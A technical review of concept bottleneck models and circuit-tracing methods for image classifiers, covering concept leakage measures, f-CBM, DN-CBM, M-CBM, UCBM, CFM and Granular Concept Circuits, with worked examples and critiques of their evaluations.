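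Class predictions from PCP's concepts were mixed. An ordinary head on these concepts reached a class F1 of 95.2 for the blood cells, close to the 96.1 of a fully supervised bottleneck model. For PH2 it reached only 45.2, compared with 95.0 for an ordinary network, so the concept scores can't simply have encoded an accurate diagnosis in a form this head could use. Another method, which checks one concept at a time and can skip unreliable ones, reached 87.5 with PCP's concepts. Nahiduzzaman and colleagues also tested PCP on chest X-rays and a larger skin-lesion collection, using priors from a language model. Those images have no concept labels, so nobody knows whether such priors produce accurate concepts.

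### How a "red wing" score can encode the species

A concept score can be correct and still contain information beyond the concept. For example, a hypothetical bottleneck model classifies two equally common species, A and B, which both always have red wings. The model gives "red wing" a score of 0.71 for species A and 0.74 for species B. Its head computes 100 · (red wing − 0.725) and chooses species B if the result is positive.

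| Species | "Red wing" score | Head's result | Head's result with the score corrected to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.71 | −1.5 | 27.5 |
| B | 0.74 | 1.5 | 27.5 |

Scores of 0.71 and 0.74 both mean "present", so concept accuracy is perfect, and the head uses the difference between them to identify every bird. But both species have red wings, so wing colour can't distinguish them. The difference is leakage, which is information about the class that the concept's name doesn't cover. A user would learn only that a bird is species B because its wing is red. If an expert corrects each score to its true value of 1, the head assigns every bird to species B, and accuracy drops from 100% to 50%.

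Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure this with mutual information I, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. For concept i, with true value c_i and predicted score ĉ_i, the concepts-task leakage is

CTL_i = max( 0, [ I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y) ] / H(y) ),

where H(y) is the number of bits needed to identify the class y. With two equally common species, H(y) is 1. The score reveals the species completely, which is 1 bit, and the true wing colour reveals nothing, so CTL is 1. A related measure, interconcept leakage (ICL), applies the same idea to pairs of concepts. If the score for "long bill" also encoded the species, it would reveal more about "red wing" than the true labels do.

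Models often leak because the concept list is incomplete. In an example from Parisini and colleagues, a model recommends cancer treatment using concepts visible in a local biopsy, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, so training can push that information into the score for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly change the information about spread as well. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) accepts that well-controlled task leakage can be useful when the concepts are insufficient, but considers leakage between concepts always undesirable.

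Concept accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on pictures of simple 3D shapes, with concept-loss weights of 0.1 and 0.01. Both detected the concepts perfectly and predicted the class almost equally well. When the researchers replaced every concept score with its true value, the first model matched a head trained separately on the true concepts, while the second fell 67 percentage points short.

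A concept label specifies what a detector should output, but not which evidence in the image it should use. In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025, revised 2026), Huang, Lai and Yue covered the parts of a bird that certain concepts refer to. The scores for several of those concepts rose when they should have fallen, yet the model still recognized the bird as a green violetear. This is only one picture, but the result is what one would expect if the concept scores carried evidence for the species from elsewhere in the image.

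Huang and colleagues also grouped the network's filters, the units that respond to particular patterns, by how similar their activations were. They then measured how consistently the filters in a group correlated with the same concept. On the birds, an ordinary bottleneck model scored 0.610, and one trained with an extra term for grouping filters scored 0.858, though their concept accuracies were 90.8% and 90.6%. Two networks can therefore predict concepts about equally well while their filters are organized differently. These numbers come from single training runs, and mixed filters are not a direct measure of leakage.

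### Why corrected concepts are an imperfect test

Correcting concept scores tests whether the head can use the concepts as people define them. Parisini and colleagues argue that a drop in accuracy after correction always indicates leakage, but a good result doesn't rule it out. For instance, concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a vector and receive corrected concepts during training, can respond better to corrections while leaking more.

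The claim about a drop is probably too strong. A head may have been trained on scores of 0.3 and 0.7, so a corrected value of 1 can make its prediction wrong even if the original scores carried no extra information. Correcting some concepts and leaving others can also create a combination that was not in the head's training data.

The leakage measures have a different weakness because they measure what the concept scores contain, not what the head uses. In *Measuring What Matters*, the ECBM model had a CTL of 0.0017, compared with 0.0523 for an ordinary bottleneck model. The low CTL is misleading because ECBM predicts the label from the image, not from its concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats such bypasses as a further route for leakage, but a measure of the concept scores alone can't detect them.

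### f-CBM: penalizing the extra information

Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, turn CTL into a training penalty. Their model, f-CBM, takes both pictures and text and uses CLIP to encode them. Its leakage loss is

L_leak = ( [ Î(ĉ_i; y) − Î(c_i; y) ] / H(y) )²,

where Î is an estimate of the mutual information. Unlike CTL, the squared version also penalizes scores that carry less information about the class than the labels do. The weight of the penalty starts at zero and rises during training, so that the model can first learn the concepts.

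f-CBM estimates the information by placing a bell-shaped curve around each score in a batch and adding the curves up. It then compares how common a score is within its own class with how common it is overall. In the example with two red-winged species, a score of 0.74 is twice as common among birds of species B as among all birds, which corresponds to 1 bit of information.

The width of the curves depends on the spread of all the scores, which could hide the kind of leakage in the example. With 64 birds scoring 0.71 or 0.74, the width is about 0.007, narrow enough to keep the two scores distinct. If half of the birds instead have no red wings and score 0.1, the width rises to 0.14, almost five times the gap between 0.71 and 0.74. The curves for the two species then blur together and the penalty nearly vanishes, although the head could still separate the species. Parisini and colleagues use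 an estimator based on nearest neighbours, which adapts better to small local differences.

f-CBM also replaces the linear head with a one-layer Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN). A linear head multiplies each concept score by a fixed weight, whereas the KAN passes each score through a learned curve and adds up the results. The curve can level off, for example, so that an article's score for "athletic performance" stops adding to the evidence for "Sports" beyond a certain point. Moreau and colleagues argue that a head that is too simple forces the concept layer to compensate by leaking. The KAN still adds separate contributions, so it can't represent a rule that depends on a combination of two concepts.

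### What f-CBM's ablation and interventions show

The ablation used N24News, a collection of illustrated news articles, with 195 concepts and four classes. Adding the leakage loss reduced CTL from 0.279 to 0.075, and class accuracy fell only from 98.18% to 97.97%. Replacing the linear head with the KAN reduced CTL from 0.208 to 0.145 and the error in the concept scores from 0.220 to 0.107.

Each of these figures seems to be an average over both versions of the other component, since either pair of CTL values has a mean of about 0.177. If so, and if the full model has the CTL of 0.005 and the concept error of 0.079 given in the main comparison, the four versions come out like this:

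| Head | CTL, no leakage loss | CTL, leakage loss | Concept error, no leakage loss | Concept error, leakage loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.271 | 0.145 | 0.203 | 0.237 |
| KAN | 0.285 | 0.005 | 0.135 | 0.079 |

On this reading, the KAN does not reduce leakage without the leakage loss. This makes sense, because a more flexible head can use hidden information as well as compensate for a poor fit. With a linear head, the leakage loss also makes the concept scores slightly less accurate. The two components work well only together, which the published averages do not show.

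A CTL of 0.005 is an average over 195 concepts, so the total leakage could still be large. If each concept leaked a different 0.5% of the information about the class, together they would leak nearly all of it. Measuring the information in all the scores jointly would show whether this happens.

The reference for "extra" information is also uncertain. The researchers scored the news articles' pictures with CLIP and their text with a text encoder, then treated the sum of the two scores as the true concept value, without using human labels. Any systematic error in these scores therefore counts as permitted information. For example, if CLIP attributes a red eye to every red bird, a model that learns to do the same has a CTL of zero.

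Moreau and colleagues tested interventions on N24News by replacing predicted scores with these surrogate labels, starting with the concepts whose correction had helped most on separate validation data. Only f-CBM improved consistently. Label-free CBM barely changed, and CT-CBM, which uses a side path during training, got worse. A bottleneck model with an independently trained head improved at first, then levelled off and declined slightly. Leakage can't easily explain that decline, because the head was trained only on the reference concepts and never had access to leaked information.

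The experiment compares f-CBM with other methods but not with f-CBM without its leakage loss, so its success could come from the KAN, more accurate concepts or lower leakage. There was also little room for improvement, since f-CBM already classified 97.7% of the articles correctly.

The results for birds are less favourable, although Moreau and colleagues conclude that f-CBM consistently leaks least. With the larger of two CLIP encoders, CTL was 0.045 for f-CBM and 0.025 for the independently trained model. f-CBM was much more accurate than that model (85.3% compared with 72.3%) but less accurate than plain CLIP (95.8%). The task covered only 15 species, and each picture came with a program-generated description based on the bird's annotated attributes. f-CBM could therefore get an attribute such as a red wing from the text instead of the picture.

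*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) also limits the information in concept scores, and reports less leakage on two older measures, OIS and NIS. Parisini and colleagues found that both measures are well above zero even for models that can't leak, so the improvement is hard to interpret.

### Which ablations measure alignment or faithfulness

| Component added | Effect on concepts | Effect on class accuracy | Effect on interventions |
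|---|---|---|---|
| CSS, contrastive loss | not measured | not measured | not measured |
| CSS, concept loss | not measured | not measured | not measured |
| PCP, KL term (blood cells) | accuracy 81.6% → 90.2% | not measured | not measured |
| PCP, entropy term (blood cells) | accuracy 89.2% → 90.2% | not measured | not measured |
| f-CBM, leakage loss (news) | error 0.170 → 0.158 | 98.18% → 97.97% | not measured |
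| f-CBM, KAN head (news) | error 0.220 → 0.107 | about 98% with either head | not measured |

PCP's ablation measures alignment because it compares the concepts with human labels. It doesn't show whether the model detected a concept or inferred it from the diagnosis. f-CBM's concept error measures agreement with CLIP and a text encoder. Its leakage scores also concern alignment, since they measure whether a concept's score contains information beyond the concept it is named for. The changes in class accuracy measure neither alignment nor faithfulness.

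SL-CBM includes an ablation that CSS lacks, for a contrastive loss of the same form. The model produces a map of where each concept appears, and an entropy term keeps the maps concise. On RIVAL, adding the contrastive loss left concept accuracy about the same but made class accuracy and the overlap between the maps and human outlines less stable. Very high weights on the entropy term made the maps too sparse and performance much worse. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues call both terms essential in their conclusion, but they turn the contrastive loss off in their standard settings. The ablation result may not apply to CSS, where most images have no concept labels and the contrastive loss can help more.

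Overlap with human outlines measures alignment. The SL-CBM ablation also includes a test closer to faithfulness, which masks the image according to a map and measures the change in the predicted probability of the class. Without the contrastive loss, one score based on this test improved and another got worse, possibly because the maps covered larger areas.

The deletion tests in LAD's ablation confirmed that its directions mattered but did not check their names. Similarly, the head in all these bottleneck models uses the concept scores by construction, but it is an open question whether it relies on the part of each score that matches the concept's name. Correcting f-CBM's concepts with human labels, with and without its leakage loss, would address this question directly.

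## Naming the dimensions of a sparse autoencoder: DN-CBM and M-CBM

DN-CBM and M-CBM use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find concepts in the encoder's activations, then look for words to describe them, whereas CSS, PCP and f-CBM start from a list of concept names and train a score to match each one. The SAE had the lowest SURF_EMD of the methods in the SURF comparison.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds concepts

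An SAE has two layers. The first turns the activations a into concept scores,

h = ReLU( W_E(a − b) + c ),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The second rebuilds the activations from the scores,

â = W_D h + b.

Each column of W_D is the direction of one concept, also called a dimension of the SAE. Training adjusts both layers to minimize the average over all images of

‖a − â‖² + λ‖h‖₁.

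The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the concept scores, so it favours explaining each image with few concepts. There is no alignment loss or fidelity term. An SAE usually has more concepts than activations, because many researchers believe networks represent more features than they have units.

Suppose an encoder has two activations and the SAE has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). With b at zero, its first layer could compute

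h₁ = ReLU(a₁ − 3a₂/4), h₂ = ReLU(a₂ − 4a₁/3) and h₃ = ReLU(5a₁/3 + 5a₂/4 − 5).

| Activations | SAE's scores | Penalty, λ = 0.1 | Scores without the third direction | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3, 0, 0 | 0.3 | 3, 0 | 0.3 |
| (0, 4) | 0, 4, 0 | 0.4 | 0, 4 | 0.4 |
| (3, 4) | 0, 0, 5 | 0.5 | 3, 4 | 0.7 |

Both sets of scores reconstruct all three images perfectly, so the penalty determines which is better. The penalty also shrinks the scores a little, because lowering the 5 to 4.95 adds 0.0025 to the error but reduces the penalty by 0.005.

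Sparsity therefore helps to choose among concept sets with the same reconstruction, but a person might choose differently. If the first direction stands for a beak and the second for wings, the third image contains both. It scores zero on each and 5 on a combined concept, so a user who reads the zero for the beak as "no beak" would be wrong.

### DN-CBM: the nearest word in CLIP's space

*Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) trained an SAE on CLIP's image activations for pictures from CC3M, a large collection of captioned web images. For CLIP's ResNet-50 encoder, the SAE turns 1,024 activations into 8,192 concept scores.

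DN-CBM names a concept by comparing its direction with CLIP's text vectors for the 20,000 most frequent English words and choosing the word with the highest cosine similarity. The direction is what the SAE would reconstruct if only that concept were present, and CLIP's training places images near their captions, so the nearest word is a reasonable guess. But the name depends only on W_D, while W_E determines which images get a high score. A concept could therefore be named "fog" even if its score also rises for smoke.

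Finally, DN-CBM trains a sparse linear head on the concept scores. It uses the same SAE for every task and changes only the head. On ImageNet, DN-CBM reached 72.9% accuracy, compared with 73.3% for a linear classifier on the original activations and 67.5% for Label-free CBM with the same encoder.

This small loss of accuracy is not evidence about whether the names are correct. As with random directions, a linear head can nearly recover the original class scores if the SAE reconstructs the activations well and the head can use all the concepts.

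### What people saw in the concepts

To test the concepts and their names, Rao and colleagues asked 22 people inside their organization to rate 15 SAE dimensions and nine of CLIP's own units, which an earlier method had named. They sampled five of the SAE dimensions from the 2,000 whose directions were closest to their assigned words, five from the middle and five from the 2,000 furthest away. For each dimension or unit, participants saw 12 images, the four highest-scoring from each of three datasets, and rated whether the images shared a recognizable concept and whether the name described it.

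The SAE's dimensions were more consistent than CLIP's units, and their names were generally more accurate. Dimensions were less consistent when their directions were less similar to the words that named them, and the group with the lowest similarity did poorly. That group represents about a quarter of the SAE's dimensions, although the five tested are a small sample of its 2,000. Some dimensions were consistent but had the wrong name. As in BotCL's user study, participants could not see how often a dimension missed its concept.

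However, the SAE matched human labels less closely than CLIP did when asked directly for each attribute. Rao and colleagues compared the two on SUN Attributes, a collection of scene photographs with 102 annotated attributes. They used the Jaccard index, which is the number of attributes reported by both the method and the annotators, divided by the number reported by either. The SAE scored 18.3% and CLIP scored 22.0%.

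### Removing "bridge" from the vocabulary

Two dimensions of the SAE originally shared a name referring to bridges, although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. When Rao and colleagues added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the vocabulary, each dimension received the name of the bridge type it responded to. When they instead removed "bridge", the names became "prague", a city known for an arch bridge, and "lisbon", a city known for a suspension bridge.

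None of these changes affects the SAE, the head or any prediction. The method always returns the nearest word, even if no word fits, so a user who sees "prague" has no warning that a better name was missing. Showing the cosine similarity next to the name would help.

DN-CBM's explanations can therefore fail in three separate ways:

| Failure | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The dimension has no coherent meaning | Its top images have nothing recognizable in common | Ask people whether the images share a concept |
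| The dimension is coherent but has the wrong name | "prague" for arch bridges | Hide the name and ask people for their own |
| The name is right but the classifier ignores the dimension | "asleep" in a classifier that gives it no weight | Check its weight, or change its score and observe the prediction |

One experiment depended on both the names and the weights. Rao and colleagues trained a head to distinguish land birds from water birds using pictures in which every land bird was on land and every water bird on water. They kept the five largest weights for each class and set the rest to zero, so a correctly named "asleep" dimension had no influence here. Judging by the names alone, they divided the ten remaining concepts into birds (such as "sparrow" and "gull") and other things (such as "forest" and "beach"). They then tested the model on birds in both settings:

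| Concepts kept | All images | Land birds on water | Water birds on land |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 82.8% | 71.3% | 57.5% |
| Five bird concepts | 89.4% | 86.6% | 71.3% |
| Five others | 60.8% | 28.5% | 28.8% |

If the names had nothing to do with the dimensions, keeping the "bird" half would have been as likely to hurt as to help. The result is therefore good evidence that most of these ten names fit at least roughly. "Sparrow" would pass the test even if its dimension responded to small birds in general. One of the concepts counted as "other" was named "clic", which is meaningless to a user.

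### M-CBM: names as instructions for a new concept layer

DN-CBM requires CLIP because it names each dimension after the nearest word, which it can find only if the image encoder has a matching text encoder. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one behind LCBM) proposes Mechanistic CBM (M-CBM), a method for any trained classifier. M-CBM trains an SAE on the classifier's own activations and discards dimensions that are rarely active.

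To decide how many to discard, they measure the share of the classifier's performance that the SAE preserves,

1 − [ L(â) − L(a) ] / [ L(0) − L(a) ],

where L is the classification loss with reconstructed, original or all-zero activations. If these losses are 1.4, 1 and 5, the SAE preserves 90%. They remove as many dimensions as they can without lowering this figure by more than about one percentage point. The classifier's output thus influences which concepts survive, although the SAE's loss does not include it.

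GPT-4.1, a language model that accepts images, then names each remaining dimension. Its input is ten images that activate the dimension, with the relevant region highlighted, and ten that don't. It is not allowed to use class names. The highlighting can cause errors. Some concepts for moles received names about skin tone, probably because the highlighting changed how the surrounding skin looked.

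De Santis and colleagues treat a dimension's name as only a hypothesis, so their final model doesn't use the SAE's scores. Instead, for each concept, GPT-4.1 labels up to about 1,000 images as showing it or not, guided by the name and a grid of the 25 images that activate the dimension most. The researchers then use these labels to train a new concept layer on the frozen encoder, and a sparse linear head predicts the class.

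Relearning the concepts reduces the harm from a wrong name. If GPT-4.1 called the arch-bridge dimension "stone towers" and labelled the images to match, the new layer would learn to detect stone towers, and its score would match its name. But the original classifier may never have used stone towers. Relearning can therefore align scores with names while weakening their connection to the original classifier. De Santis and colleagues hope that such models can approximate that classifier, but in their main comparison they report accuracy on the true classes, not agreement with the original's predictions.

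GPT-4.1's labels are imperfect. On randomly chosen bird pictures, it agreed with the human attribute labels 69.5% of the time with reference images and 65.9% without them. Showing it one picture at a time instead of 25 raised agreement to 74.0%, but on ImageNet this would have increased the cost from $370 to $9,250. The human labels are noisy too, so these figures probably understate GPT-4.1's accuracy.

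### Five concepts per prediction

To compare models fairly, De Santis and colleagues control the Number of Contributing Concepts (NCC). For each image and class, they multiply every concept score by its weight, ignore the signs, and count how many of the largest contributions it takes to reach 95% of the total. NCC is the average count. The VLG-CBM paper's measure, NEC, counts non-zero weights instead, so limiting it leaves few concepts in the whole model if there are few classes.

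For one picture of a bridegroom, M-CBM's five largest contributions were 4.07, 2.06, 1.62, 1.27 and 0.46, and the remaining 2,643 concepts added 0.26. If those small contributions all have the same sign, the total is 9.74. Four concepts cover 93% of it and five cover 97%, so the count of contributing concepts is five. The largest contribution to identifying the groom came from a concept describing the bride, "bride in white wedding dress holding bouquet".

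Accuracies are measured at an NCC of 5 or, where marked "mean", averaged over six NCC limits from 5 to 30. The skin-lesion column gives balanced accuracy.

| Method | Birds | Birds, mean | Skin lesions | ImageNet | ImageNet, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 76.7% | 76.7% | 75.4% | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| M-CBM | 73.7% | 74.2% | 70.1% | 72.2% | 73.6% |
| VLG-CBM, every image labelled | 69.1% | 72.3% | 64.6% | not run | not run |
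| Label-free CBM | 58.1% | 71.1% | 64.3% | 62.2% | 69.1% |
| DN-CBM, CLIP ViT-B/16 | 48.1% | 66.2% | 42.5% | 60.2% | 70.0% |
| DN-CBM, CLIP ResNet-50 | 38.2% | 49.0% | 39.9% | 46.7% | 57.2% |

M-CBM is the most accurate concept model throughout, and its lead is largest when only a few concepts may contribute. DN-CBM loses much of its accuracy under this limit, which supports the earlier point that its results with an unrestricted head depended on using many dimensions. However, DN-CBM also used a different encoder, CLIP, while the other models used networks trained on the task itself. CLIP's general training gave DN-CBM few concepts for medical images, and its explanation for one melanoma listed "magnesium" and "ted".

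### "Bird pizza"

The table uses a modified VLG-CBM because De Santis and colleagues excluded the original after a control experiment on the birds. In that experiment, they replaced every concept name with "bird" and a random word, such as "bird pizza". They kept the number of concepts the same, and for the original VLG-CBM they also kept each phrase's assignment to particular species. Including the word "bird" made the detector more likely to find a match in some pictures.

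The original VLG-CBM still came close to the accuracy of the unexplained classifier, at an NCC of only about 1.5. With its real names it did the same. The cause is the annotation step described earlier, which looks for a phrase only in pictures of the classes that list it. Suppose "bird pizza" is on the list for species A but not species B, and the detector draws a box for it in 80% of all bird pictures:

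| Pictures searched for "bird pizza" | Labelled "present", species A | Labelled "present", species B | What the labels teach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those of species A | 80% | 0% | to recognize species A |
| All pictures | 80% | 80% | nothing about the species |

When De Santis and colleagues searched every picture for every phrase, accuracy dropped substantially with both random and real names, though it was slightly higher with the real names at a low NCC.

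The control shows that the original VLG-CBM's accuracy is not evidence that its names fit, even when one or two concepts account for nearly the whole prediction. Limiting the number of concepts usually guards against random directions, but it can't help when the labels put the class into a single concept. Some of the real phrases may still be right, since a "red bill" score might detect both red bills and the species. Testing this would require comparing the scores with labels for red bills on birds of other species.

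M-CBM also did surprisingly well with random names. The real names gave better accuracy at an NCC between 3 and 5, but the difference mostly disappeared at about 10 and above. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that random words still perform far above chance, so NCC doesn't eliminate leakage. They ran this control only on the birds, so it's unclear how much of M-CBM's accuracy on ImageNet and the skin lesions depends on its names.

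Even the advantage at a low NCC may not come entirely from the names. De Santis and colleagues removed the grids of reference images for the random phrases, because the images would have revealed the original concept. The real concepts therefore had both a meaningful name and 25 example images. Running M-CBM with real names but no reference images would separate the effect of the names from that of the images.

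They did test whether reference images can override a name, by replacing five of the 25 images with pictures of a different attribute. GPT-4.1 then wrongly reported the intended concept in 23.2% of pictures that showed the other attribute, compared with 19.8% of ordinary negatives. The difference was not statistically significant, but only 293 pictures showed the other attribute, so the test could easily have missed a small effect.

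Other results also show that accuracy doesn't always track concept quality. De Santis and colleagues measured how often a concept's score is higher for a picture with the concept than for one without it, using labels from the same annotation process. For the birds, M-CBM scored 90.0% and the modified VLG-CBM 62.0%, where guessing gives 50%. M-CBM's test was probably easier, because its labelled pictures either strongly activated a dimension or didn't activate it at all. When an open-source model replaced GPT-4.1, M-CBM's score dropped to 74.5%, but its mean accuracy on the birds only fell from 74.2% to 74.0%. On ImageNet with an NCC of 5, the same replacement lowered accuracy from 72.2% to 56.8%.

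### UCBM: concepts without names

*Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2025) introduces UCBM, a model that does not name its concepts. UCBM uses CRAFT's matrix factorization to find concept directions in the classifier's activations and shows each concept as a set of image crops. It scores an image by the cosine similarity between its activations and each direction, subtracts a learned offset, keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. A linear head then predicts the class from these scores.

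On ImageNet, UCBM reached 79.3% accuracy, compared with 80.9% for the original network, and used 42 of its 3,000 concepts per image. UCBM's concepts had no names to replace, so Schrodi and colleagues replaced the discovered directions with random ones as a control. As they reduced k, accuracy fell quickly with the random directions but remained high with the discovered ones. This shows that the discovered directions carry more useful information than random ones, but not that people can understand them.

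Schrodi and colleagues manually inspected 100 concepts and found that 12 mixed unrelated things. When they removed the blade from a picture of a saw, the similarity for a blade concept fell from about 0.5 to 0.25. They call this behaviour faithful, but a score that changes with the presence of the object shown in the crops is evidence of alignment rather than faithfulness.

Leaving concepts unnamed avoids wrong names, but users still have to work out what a concept's crops have in common. GPT-4o, another language model that accepts images, called one concept "motorcycle racing" although its crops included a baseball player and a cyclist. Schrodi and colleagues suspect that the concept represents safety equipment. A user could make the same mistake with an unnamed concept, and nobody would have a written name to check.

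### CFM: testing names against a random baseline

*CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) returns to SAEs and CLIP but finds concepts in image patches instead of whole images. It arranges the SAE's dimensions in nested groups and trains the smallest group to reconstruct the activations on its own, which encourages that group to learn general concepts. The later dimensions add detail. CFM treats concept A as the parent of concept B if A is nearly always active where B is.

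A detailed concept's direction may contain only what distinguishes it from its parent, which affects how it is named. Suppose the text vectors for "turtle", "leatherback turtle" and "leather" point along (1, 0), (0.95, 0.31) and (0, 1). A parent concept has the direction (4, 0) and its child has (0, 1). The child's direction alone would give it the name "leather". CFM adds the parent's direction before looking for the nearest phrase. The sum is (4, 1), which is closest to "leatherback turtle".

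Wittenmayer and colleagues tested CFM's names against labels written by people, a kind of test that LAD lacks. They showed people the top images for each of 908 concepts with the names hidden and asked for a label of one or two words. They then used a language model to measure how similar these labels were to CFM's names. The labels were significantly more similar to CFM's names than to names drawn at random from CFM's list.

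The second test uses a language model, gpt-5-mini, instead of human participants. For each COCO picture, the model judged whether each of the ten strongest concepts' names described something present. The baseline used names drawn at random from the same method's concept set. CFM had the most accurate names of the methods tested and the largest improvement over its baseline.

The baseline matters because vague names are easy to get right. If one method's names fit 60% of the time and its random names fit 50%, most of its success comes from general words such as "outdoors". A method that scores 55% against a baseline of 10% has much more informative names. However, random names are easy to beat. A picture of a kitchen will rarely contain a randomly chosen object such as a sailboat, so the name "oven" beats the baseline even if the dimension responds to any white appliance. The test would be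 harder if the alternative names came from concepts that are active in similar pictures.

The judge also compares names with pictures without checking the dimension itself, so a dimension with no coherent meaning could pass if its name happened to fit the scene.

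## Tracing a concept through the network: Granular Concept Circuits and FaCT

Most of the methods described so far look for concepts in one layer, usually the last one before the head. If that layer has a direction for "wheel", these methods can estimate how much it adds to the score for "school bus", but not how earlier layers computed it from the pixels. A circuit, which is a set of connected units in several layers, can help explain that. Ideally, it includes both the earlier units that produce a concept and the later ones that use it.

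According to *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), Olah and colleagues introduced the idea of circuits and studied them in InceptionV1, a convolutional network. Early researchers inspected weights and activations by hand, which takes too long for large networks, so later researchers automated the search.

### When a circuit accounts for the network's behaviour

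A circuit is faithful if it performs almost as well alone as the whole network does. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which traced how a small language model chooses the right name to complete a sentence, measures the gap as

|F(M) − F(C)|,

where F is a measure of performance, M is the full model and C is the circuit with everything else switched off. The full model scored 3.56 and the gap was 0.46, or 13%.

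A circuit can have a small gap and still leave out the network's backups. In that language model, some parts took over the task only after the researchers had switched off the main ones. Suppose a class score is the larger of two activations, a and b, which are both 5. A circuit containing only a also gives 5, so it is faithful. But a user who saw that circuit would expect removing a to lower the score, when b would keep it at 5.

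*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) therefore lists two further criteria, completeness and minimality. A circuit is complete if it includes everything the model uses for the task. Researchers test this by removing the same parts from the circuit and the full model and checking whether the two still behave alike. A circuit is minimal if every part of it is necessary.

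### How a Granular Concept Circuit grows

Earlier methods for image classifiers mostly produced one circuit per class or per set of examples. Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, instead start from a single query image and build a separate circuit for each concept they find in it. Their method (GCC) works on ordinary trained networks and needs no concept labels.

GCC first selects the units whose activation on the query image is in the top 1% across all images. Each of these root units starts a circuit. GCC then uses two scores to decide which units in the next layer to connect to the root unit.

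The Neuron Sensitivity Score measures how much each unit in the next layer depends on the root unit. GCC sets the root unit to zero, records how far each next-layer unit's activation falls, counts any rise as zero, and divides each fall by the total so that the scores sum to 1. The Semantic Flow Score measures whether two units respond to similar images, by taking the share of the root unit's most activating images that are also among the other unit's most activating images.

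For example, silencing a "stripes" unit on a picture of a zebra might have these effects:

| Next-layer unit | Activation before | Activation after | Sensitivity score | Semantic flow score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra legs | 6 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Water | 4 | 2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Horse coat | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.1 |

GCC connects two units only if both scores are high enough. It sets the threshold for sensitivity with a statistical method for detecting extreme values, and the threshold for semantic flow is the average over the target layer. If these thresholds were 0.3 and 0.2, only "zebra legs" would join the circuit. GCC then repeats the procedure from that unit, layer by layer, until it finds no more connections.

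For a picture of a scoreboard, GCC found 17 circuits, including ones that Kwon and colleagues describe as sky, flags and a clock. In a circuit for a peacock, early units responded to blue tones in general, and later units responded to blue scales and decorative patterns. Several query images can share a circuit, such as one for wheels in pictures of tanks, minibuses and moving vans.

The search only moves forward, so a circuit shows which later units depend on its root but not which earlier units activate the root. To find those, a user needs another circuit that passes through the same unit. The two scores also exclude some connections that matter. In the table, stripes suppress "horse coat", which could help the network choose zebra over horse. Silencing stripes therefore raises the activation of "horse coat", and GCC discards the link because it counts only decreases. GCC can also miss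 connections when one unit can substitute for another. If either of two curve detectors is enough to activate a wheel unit fully, silencing one at a time has no effect, so GCC connects neither to the wheel unit. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that testing combinations of units would be more thorough, but the number of combinations doubles with every additional unit.

The semantic flow score excludes links that are hard for people to interpret. For example, a curve unit may contribute to a wheel unit even though the pictures that most activate the curve unit show bananas and arches. Dropping that link makes the circuit look more coherent, but the wheel unit still depends on the curve unit.

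### What happens when the circuit is removed

To test the circuits, Kwon and colleagues set their units to zero on 100 ImageNet pictures and measured the average class score before conversion to probabilities, known as the logit. They compared this with removing the same number of units from outside the circuits, or at random:

| Network | Original logit | Circuits removed | Outside units removed | Random units removed |
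|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 17.17 | 6.41 | 16.12 | 15.66 |
| ResNet-101 | 17.46 | 6.18 | 14.58 | 13.80 |
| VGG19 | 20.94 | 12.93 | 19.93 | 19.03 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17.34 | 12.95 | 15.88 | 15.01 |

Kwon and colleagues report that removing circuit units lowers the logit by 8.67 points in ResNets, compared with 1.74 for units outside the circuit and 2.35 for random units. These figures seem to be averages over all four networks, because they nearly match the four-network averages in the table (8.61, 1.60 and 2.35). In the two ResNets alone, removing circuit units lowers the logit by 11.0 points on average.

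Kwon and colleagues conclude that the circuits are faithful and complete, but their test measures neither property as defined above. Removing a circuit tests whether it is necessary, whereas testing faithfulness requires keeping only the circuit and removing everything else. Removing units outside the circuit comes closer to that, but if a circuit contained 1,000 of a network's 20,000 units, removing 1,000 others would still leave 18,000 outside units intact. They use "complete" to mean that all units in the circuit are necessary, which is closer to minimality.

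The comparison with other units is also uneven. GCC starts from units that are unusually active on the picture, while many of the others may already be at or near zero, so setting them to zero changes little. A fairer control would remove equally active units that GCC had not connected. Kwon and colleagues were surprised that the logit fell by a similar amount with strict and loose sensitivity thresholds. They suggest that only a small part of the network responds to any one picture. The root units, which don't depend on this threshold, may instead cause most of the drop, with the connections adding little. Removing the root units alone would help test this.

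For transformers, Granular Concept Circuits measured accuracy instead. Removing the circuits lowered it from 81.9% to 36.9% for Swin-T and from 62.2% to 23.8% for CLIP, while random removal lowered it by at most 2.4 points. ViT's accuracy fell from 76.6% to 58.5%, so it still classified most pictures correctly without the circuits that GCC had found.

A second experiment removed connections in the last block of ResNet-50, starting with those with the highest sensitivity scores. ADVC, a class-level method by Rajaram and colleagues, produced a slightly steeper drop than GCC. This is expected, because ADVC ranks connections by their effect on the final decision, whereas GCC ranks them by their effect on the next layer. ADVC's ranking is therefore better for finding what mattered most to the class. GCC's advantage is that it traces individual concepts separately, such as the flags and the clock.

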